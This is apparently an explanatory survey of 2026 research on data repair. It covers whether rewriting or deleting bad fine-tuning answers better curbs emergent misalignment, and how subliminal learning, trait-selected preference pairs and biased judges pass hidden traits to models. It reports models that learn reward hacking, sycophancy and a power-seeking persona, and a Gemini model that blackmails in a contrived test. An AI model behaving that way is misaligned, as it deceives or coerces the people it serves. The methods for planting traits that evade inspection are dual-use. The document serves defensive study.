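Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two treatments as follows:

1. Mix 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with 6,849 ordinary chat examples.
2. Choose 10, 25 or 50% of the bad answers at random.
3. Leave those answers in place, delete them with their prompts, or replace each with a corrected answer to the same prompt.
4. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data, three times per version.
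5. Ask each model 56 open questions, 20 times each, and have an LLM judge rate the answers.

A small commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the corrections. Its prompt contained the question, the bad answer and instructions to give accurate and safe advice with a similar length, format and tone. The table shows the share of coherent answers that the judge rated as misaligned.

| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Rewritten |
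|---|---|---|
| none | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate by 9 points, while deleting them lowered it by 1.7. The difference was 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). With half of the bad answers treated, the difference was 12.3 points, with a narrower interval. With a tenth treated, it was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

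Every model trained for the same number of steps, so after a deletion it trained on each remaining example slightly more often. This put deletion at some disadvantage, but it can't explain the result. Deleting half the bad answers left a third of the training examples bad. Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers left 37.5% bad, yet the misalignment rate was about 7 points lower than after the deletion. One possible reason is that however many bad answers Epifano deleted, the targeted part of the data still contained only harmful medical advice.

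Rewriting also improved the model's medical answers. On 200 medical questions kept out of training, rewriting a quarter of the bad answers raised the quality score by 17.3 points out of 100, while deletion raised it by 4.5. A developer relying on standard multiple-choice medical tests would have seen neither the damage nor the repair, because all the models that took them scored within a point of the original model overall.

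### What matters in the new answer

The rewritten answers differed from the originals in wording, source and accuracy. Epifano ran several other versions to find out which of these mattered.

| Treatment | Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| reword, keeping the bad advice | 10% | 29.6% |
| replace with the dataset's own correct answers | 10% | 25.1% |
| replace with the rewriter's corrections | 10% | 24.8% |
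| delete, then add correct answers to new medical prompts | 25% | 23.1% |
| delete, then add human answers to unrelated prompts | 25% | 26.3% |
| delete, then add the rewriter's answers to those unrelated prompts | 25% | 21.8% |
| replace with the rewriter's corrections | 25% | 19.5% |

New wording alone did not help. The dataset's own correct answers, which GPT-4o had written, did about as well as the corrections, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one particular writer. But with three runs per version, differences of 2 or 3 points in either comparison could have gone unnoticed.

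Correct answers to new medical prompts improved on deletion about half as much as corrected answers to the original prompts did. The gap between the two was 3.7 points in these runs. Epifano repeated the comparison with three more runs and found a larger gap of 6.6 points, but the runs varied too much to rule out chance. Keeping the same prompts probably helps, but much of the benefit comes from having good medical answers anywhere in the data.

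The results on unrelated prompts are harder to explain. The prompts came from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Adding human answers that the askers had accepted was hardly better than deletion alone, but adding the rewriter's answers to the same prompts lowered the rate by a further 4.5 points. Perhaps many of the human answers were not very good, or perhaps it helps if the answers sound like a well-behaved AI assistant. But the rewriter also wrote the paraphrases of bad advice, which had no effect. Good advice in an assistant's voice may therefore work better than good advice or the voice alone. Epifano also told the rewriter to answer these prompts as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant, which made no measurable difference.

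Two further tests are relevant to datasets where nobody knows which answers are bad. In one, a judge picked the quarter of bad answers that seemed most harmful, and rewriting those lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than rewriting a random quarter. In the other, Epifano rewrote 685 examples from the whole mixture, about half harmless. The misalignment rate was 25.7%, close to the 24.8% after rewriting 685 bad answers. Rewriting a harmless answer may do little damage if the writer is good, whereas flipping a correct preference label always creates an error.

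### Other models, other behaviours and the three-run limit

Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers also beat deleting them on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, by 5.1 points. When Epifano used risky financial advice instead of medical advice, the difference was 14.9 points, but the interval was wide (3.4 to 26.4).

Another experiment tested reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's grading criteria without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Training on examples of reward hacking raised the model's average hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the examples barely changed the score. Replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks resulted in a score 21 points lower than deletion did, just short of the 21.3-point minimum Epifano had set beforehand for a clear success. Honest attempts at other tasks worked just as well, so this experiment showed no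 sign that keeping the same prompt mattered.

With only three runs per version, the evidence that rewriting beats deletion is much stronger than the evidence that deletion has no effect. For the 25% deletion, the interval runs from a 5.4-point reduction to a 2-point increase. In the tests with medical and financial advice, Epifano also trained only a very small set of added weights on a single layer, and training the whole model might give different results. The reward-hacking test used a larger set of added weights, spread over every layer. The choice of judge is less of a concern because three LLM judges from two companies agreed on nearly all the main comparisons.

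#### Correcting a model after the damage

Corrections worked even better when applied after the bad training than when mixed into it. Epifano took the models trained on the untouched mixture and trained them briefly on the same 1,712 corrections used in the 25% test. The misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 19.5% when the corrections were part of the original mixture. The same amount of ordinary chat data lowered it to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical prompts lowered it to 2.5%, so at this stage the corrections did not have to be for the original prompts.

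A developer who finds bad answers late may therefore not have to restart training. But Epifano did not test whether the improvement lasts through further training. The model could still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad training data, as other researchers have seen models do after similar repairs.

### Replacing a small group of answers in Gemini

A second set of experiments started from behaviours that had appeared in a real model. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported preliminary results in June 2026 in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

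- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that it is really 2026 when it summarizes documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived test scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Another used the answers in the Olmo dataset, which came from two other companies' models. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with the Gemini answers but not with the Olmo answers. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference.

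They then looked for the data responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they tried the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 prompts where an answer involved roleplay.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo dataset | trait appears |
| Olmo dataset | Gemini | trait disappears |
| none, prompts dropped | Gemini | trait almost unchanged |

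Dropping the selected answers doesn't remove the trait, even though the first two rows seem to show that those answers cause it. The Google DeepMind team attributes this to related behaviour in the remaining data, which "leaks in". Without any date prompts, the model has to generalise from Gemini's other answers. These may contain milder versions of the same doubt, or they may suggest a general character to which such doubt belongs. The team does not know which. Olmo's answers to the date prompts give the model direct examples of accepting the date, so it doesn't need to generalise from the other answers.

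This explanation fits date confusion better than blackmail. None of the other groups of prompts tested affected date confusion more than expected, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals increased blackmail, so the roleplay answers may be one of many causes. A model might also stop blackmailing because it no longer notices the opportunity. The model trained on the Olmo answers missed the opportunity slightly more often, but it also blackmailed less often than the others when it did notice.

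Negative emotion was an exception to the pattern. It fell when the team switched from Gemini's own training prompts to Olmo's, and after that, which model wrote the answers made little difference. Replacing answers does not fix a trait that comes from the choice of prompts.

### Why partial deletion does so little

Another reason deletion has a weak effect is that a model may need only a fraction of the bad examples to learn the behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect. Deleting a random fifth of the data, which leaves 16 times as many examples as the 5% sample, barely changed the rate. Deleting the fifth that they estimated to be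 most influential lowered it to about 40%.

The number of examples needed depends on the data. This dataset had no good examples to counteract the bad ones. Betley and colleagues cite a study of mixed data in which insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the examples.

Deletion can work well if it removes nearly all the bad examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. They then deleted half of the mixture, choosing which half by a different method each time.

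| How they chose the examples to delete | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| no deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| at random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| gradient-based estimate of influence | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| comparison of the model's activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| classifier trained on activations | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |

The LLM judge found 97% of the bad examples, and deleting them removed the misalignment completely. Epifano never deleted more than half of the bad answers, so those experiments do not show that rewriting is better than thorough deletion. Epifano's results are more relevant when a filter misses many errors, as the filters for noisy preference data do.

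#### Filtering ordinary behaviours

Rosser and Lee did this work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supervised by Engels and Nanda. They used the financial advice only to check their methods. Their main experiment looked at seven ordinary behaviours that a model picks up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

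This generally worked no better than deleting examples at random, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less. Even training only on coding problems produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently like an assistant.

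O'Brien, who is building a safety lab called Geodesic Research, similarly commented that Olmo's "mid-training", the stage before fine-tuning, already includes a good deal of data similar to the fine-tuning data. If so, the experiment tested whether deletion can remove something the model learned earlier, which is harder than preventing it from learning something new. When Rosser and Lee started from a model that had not been through mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, though still less well than they expected.

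They also tried one form of replacement, removing the bold markings from the training answers but leaving the words alone. The model still used bold text just as often. This result, which seems to count against replacement, is in doubt. Another commenter, who used an AI model for a quick replication attempt, found that removing bold text helped if the edits went beyond the coding data. The commenter also found that the model used bold text in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, though different test questions might explain the gap.

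### Applying the result to preference pairs

Rewriting a bad chosen response and using the original as the rejected one is the preference data repair method closest to Epifano's. Quark's pipeline does this with answers that users disliked. If both responses in the garage example were discriminatory, a rewriter could produce a fair answer, and training would then make that answer more likely and the original chosen one less likely. ROPO never writes a new chosen response, so these experiments don't support its kind of regeneration.

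Flipping the label can do the same when the rejected response is already good. In Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, though, flipping labels worked better than deletion only in the largest of the three edits.

The bad answers in these experiments were also consistent. Thousands of them taught the model to give harmful advice, and those left after deletion still did. Random label flips partly cancel out, so the ones left after deletion form less of a pattern. Replacement is therefore more likely to beat deletion when annotators or judges share a bias than when they make occasional mistakes.

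Results also depend heavily on who writes the new answers. A judge scored the medical answers for bad advice on a scale up to 100, and the originals averaged 81 while the rewrites averaged 1.7. Of the rewrites, 0.8% scored above 50 and 7.9% failed a stricter test. Both figures are well below the replacement error rates of at least 20% estimated earlier for ROPO on TL;DR. But Epifano's writer had an easier task, since nearly every answer it received really was bad and the questions had fairly clear right answers. An error rate this low is less likely on questions people disagree about.

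In the 10% test, the misalignment rate was 28.4% after deletion, 24.8% with corrections and 29.6% with paraphrases that kept the bad advice. If the rate rises in proportion to the share of bad replacements, replacement would beat deletion until about three-quarters of the new answers were bad. This estimate is very rough, because none of these differences is reliable with three runs. It would also be too high for most preference datasets. Epifano's data already contained thousands of bad answers, so a few hundred more made little difference, but the same number could do real harm in a mostly clean dataset.

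The model that writes the replacement answers must also not share the fault being repaired. The Olmo answers removed date confusion because they came from models that accepted the date. New answers from Gemini would probably have kept the problem, even if each looked fine individually. A model that repairs its own training data has the same weakness, and a different model may introduce new faults. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how number sequences from a misaligned model made another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with known negative associations.

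## What generated and model-selected data passes on

A model trained on repaired pairs can pick up an unwanted habit even if a developer has checked every pair and found the chosen response better. Each pair may favour the habit too slightly for a reader to notice, but the effect adds up over thousands of pairs that favour it. This bias can come from the model that wrote the responses, the rule that selected the pairs or the judge that compared them.

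### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested this as follows:

1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by prompting or fine-tuning it. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write data about something else, such as number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning.
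3. Remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining data.
5. Test the student for the trait.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4.1 students trained on a teacher's numbers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Misalignment also passed to students through mathematical reasoning, even though Cloud and colleagues had kept only correct and harmless examples. Neither LLM classifiers nor the researchers who read the data themselves could reliably find the trait in it.

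The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher.

This condition matters for data repair because developers often generate responses with a close relative of the model they are training. ROPO uses the model itself. Training a model on its own random samples is harmless because each step raises the probability of one response and lowers the probability of others, and these changes cancel on average. They no longer cancel when some process selects which samples to train on.

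### When the effect disappears

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The rank sets how many weights are added. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the test had none.

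*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traces the first result to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need larger steps, and once the team tuned the learning rate for each rank, students trained at the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly with 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

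These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical result, because Feng and colleagues reported results from the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, excluding models whose answers became incoherent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer under full fine-tuning with AdamW, the usual training algorithm, at any of eight learning rates, though a simpler algorithm did produce some transfer.

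Preference training can also pass on a trait through numbers. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post by the same group, the chosen response in each pair was the teacher's number sequence and the rejected one came from the unprompted model. DPO on about 26,000 such pairs had almost no effect, but DPO on about 250,000 passed on the trait at every rank. One round of ROPO on UltraFeedback adds only 12,800 new pairs, which is mildly reassuring, but ordinary sentences can carry much more information about their writer than numbers do.

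### Traits in ordinary answers

With ordinary text, teacher and student no longer need to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive sentiment about Catholicism, the UK or Ronald Reagan between model families through normal-looking answers. Feng and colleagues note that later work found faint traces of the preference in such data, which LLM judges and people can often spot. The text may therefore contain weak hints rather than a hidden code that only related models share. Skills can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher was trained to count letters, and its answers to general instructions improved letter counting in another copy of the same model.

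Training on another model's answers can even change how a model identifies itself. Zhong, in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), fine-tuned models on 1,000 answers to everyday questions after removing the names of AI models and companies. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of its answers to identity questions after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Training the same model on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect. Zhong suggests that models learn during pretraining to associate Claude's style with the name Claude.

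To test this, Zhong had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models, but the third kept about half of it. The new identity may be shallow. A Qwen model that often claimed to be Claude still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, while Claude called the island's status contested. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between models mean little.

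### Sycophancy from harmless preference pairs

A more worrying case comes from the Olmo 3 preference data, half of which consists of the Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B pairs described earlier. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Yet the researchers found no example of the behaviour in the data. Only 4% of the pairs contained a multi-turn conversation, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact.

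The model seems to have learned a difference between the two writers. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to a response. DPO therefore rewards everything $C$ does more often than $R$, including things that played no part in the developer's choice of writers. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the Olmo model gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

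They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other preference-training methods increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Training models only to imitate the chosen responses had less than half the effect.

Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. The team chose them with Goodfire's method, which ranks pairs by the model's activations and had worked on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. The signal was probably spread across many pairs rather than concentrated in a small group.

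The same reasoning applies to ROPO, although Blank and colleagues did not test it. If GPT-4 wrote many of the original responses and gives in to users more often than the model does, the new pairs would tend to teach the model to give in, even if GPT-4's answers are better. Selecting among candidates could strengthen or weaken this tendency.

### Choosing pairs by a hidden trait

A dataset can also pass on a trait without any new text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, such as "You really love owls". They give each pair a score:

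$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_c\mid x,s) - \log \pi(y_r\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a teacher model. The first bracket is its preference for the chosen response when it has the trait prompt, and the second is its preference without the prompt. A pair scores highly if the prompt strengthens the preference for the chosen response. The method, logit-linear selection, keeps the highest-scoring pairs. A new model then trains on these pairs without the prompt.

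In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain that the researchers first remove examples directly related to the trait. Training on the remaining selected pairs can still make a model mention a particular animal, adopt a power-seeking persona, or reply in another language even though all the examples are in English. The selected pairs also affect models from other families.

This happens because most pairs are slightly correlated with any trait, in one direction or the other, and selection keeps those correlated in the same direction. Suppose each of 25,000 selected pairs pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The variation hides the push in any single pair, but across the dataset the pushes add up to 500, while the variation grows only to about 158.

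In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested the method on more serious traits. They used a 1-billion-parameter teacher to choose 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. Compared with random subsets, those selected for sycophancy or misalignment increased these traits in the teacher's own model and in four unrelated ones.

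Penalising drift from the reference model more heavily does not prevent this. Feng and colleagues found that raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the liking for owls that the model picked up from the selected pairs. At 0.02, it picked up almost none. They suggest that constraints on training favour simple changes to a model, and that a general liking for owls is simpler than a separate adjustment for each pair.

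### The link to loss-guided selection

The terms of the score can be regrouped by response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}$$

This score times $\beta$ is the DPO margin, with the prompted teacher in place of the model in training and the unprompted teacher as the reference model. The DPO loss falls as the margin rises, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest score gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest loss. The orders can differ if developers adjust the score for length, as Hu and colleagues do.

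Loss-guided selection therefore has the same form as logit-linear selection, with what the model has learned since the reference in place of the trait prompt. If early training has made the model slightly more sycophantic, pairs whose chosen response is the more sycophantic one will have a somewhat lower loss. ROPO is then more likely to keep those pairs and to pick new ones that also favor sycophancy. This is an inference from the two formulas, and none of these experiments tested it on ROPO.

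There are also good reasons to expect a weaker effect in ROPO:

| | Logit-linear selection | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the score reflects | one deliberately chosen trait | everything learned since the reference |
| Share kept | about 3% of pairs in Hu and colleagues' test | 80% of old pairs, one in six new candidates |
| Average score above the pool's average | 2.2 standard deviations | 0.35 for old pairs, about 1 for new pairs |
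| Margins when training on the selection starts | zero | often already high |

The third row is a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores and, for the new pairs, independent responses of similar quality. By this estimate, ROPO selects much less strictly. Most of what a model learns from preference data should also be what the developer intended, so a high margin will often reflect a good label. New pairs make up only a fifth of the data in each round.

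The last row matters because high-margin pairs have little influence on training only until developers reset the reference model or use the repaired dataset to train a new model from scratch. A repaired dataset that is safe for the model that helped repair it could therefore pass that model's habits on to its successor.

However, selection does not always strengthen a trait. Blank and colleagues used the same score to choose the most sycophantic subsets of the Qwen pairs, and these had hardly more effect than random subsets. Selection did work on Tulu 2.5. The difference may be because the Qwen pairs all carry the signal to a similar degree, which leaves little to select.

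### Do judges favour their own kind?

If an outside judge selects the new pairs, its preferences matter too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compare answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared answers from all four families, including answers from other models in its own family, but never its own answers. The researchers collected 9,312 judgments, presenting every pair in both orders.

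Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias towards their own model family by comparing different judges of the same answers. Across the four families, answers won more often with a judge from their own family than with the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Qwen and Yi had the same bias. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi showed no bias, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

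Answer length and general similarity in style did not explain this advantage, and it remained when the analysis included human judgments. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of an answer from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, and the judges were fairly weak. They agreed with the human consensus on 57% of the pairs that had one, and swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55%.

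Other studies disagree about whether judges favour their own text specifically:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found the bias in most pairings of a judge with a related writer. In one pairing, with LLaMA-3-70B as the writer, it was 5.2 points beyond the preferences of people and unrelated judges.
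- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text. It cites a study of 20 judges comparing answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine did the opposite.
- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which have no writing style. The bias disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labels alone changed the scores, with "self" raising them and "other" lowering them.

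These results are easier to reconcile if the judges' bias is mainly a preference for familiar text. Such a bias would vary with the models involved, extend to related models and disappear when there is no prose to judge. It would also affect ROPO less directly, because ROPO's implicit reward favours only text that has become more familiar during training.

A judge's bias is probably a smaller problem than a poor choice of models to write the responses. Suppose a developer replaces 12,800 pairs with answers from two equally good models, and the judge picks the model from its own family 56.7% of the time instead of 50%. That model then writes about 860 more of the chosen responses than it would with an unbiased judge. If it gives in to objections in 40% of cases and the other model does so in 4%, the logarithm that Blank and colleagues use to predict sycophancy is 0.22. It would be 2.30 if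 the first model had written every chosen response and the second every rejected one. By this measure, the judge's bias has about a tenth of the effect of that choice of models, though its effect could grow if developers keep only the judge's highest-scoring answers.

A judge that prefers long answers can also widen the gap by adding to the length differences between writers, which were already large in the Olmo data.

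### Which defences help

**Mixing writers.** The other half of the main Olmo preference data uses responses from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on that half alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues also replaced the mixed responses in another dataset, Tülu 3, with responses from the two Qwen models to the same prompts. Training on the original responses had slightly reduced sycophancy, but training on the new ones more than doubled it. The judge's choices also changed, so the mix of writers may not explain the difference. The result for the 23-model data fitted the same trend as the results for single writers, so the average difference between the chosen and rejected writers seems to matter more than the number of writers. Developers can estimate that difference cheaply by testing the writers before generating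 any data.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the writer's identity removed only about 8% of the bias, but it should still prevent the bias that comes from labels.

**Using an independent selector.** A judge from a different model family than any of the writers avoids family preference but can still have other biases. The selector must differ from more than the model in training, because pairs selected by a trait prompt affect unrelated models too. A panel of judges helps only if its members have different biases. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Showing each pair in both orders is an easy extra check, although treating every reversal as a tie discards some real preferences.

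People who spot-check the data can catch wrong labels and measure a judge's preference for length or for certain writers. A check of 100 pairs is too small to measure a preference for certain writers, because one writer's share of wins would have a sampling error of about 5 points, nearly as large as the average family advantage. With 1,000 pairs, the error falls to 1.6 points. Reading pairs is unlikely to reveal a trait that is spread thinly across the dataset.

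**Searching the dataset for a hidden prompt.** Hu and colleagues built a tool to search for the system prompt that best explains the training data. It first optimizes a string of numbers in place of a prompt, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. On preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment, at least one of three attempts usually pointed to the trait, while random pairs almost always gave generic prompts. The team tested only datasets they had built to contain a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect.

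Hu and colleagues trained models on random subsets to check that selection had caused the change in behaviour. ROPO's published tests lack this comparison, but it would work there too. A developer could train one model on the candidates with the lowest loss and another on randomly chosen candidates for the same prompts, then test both for sycophancy, length, refusals and other traits that nobody meant to change. Comparing the random-selection model with a third, trained on the dataset with the doubtful pairs deleted, would show whether the new text had changed these traits even before any selection.
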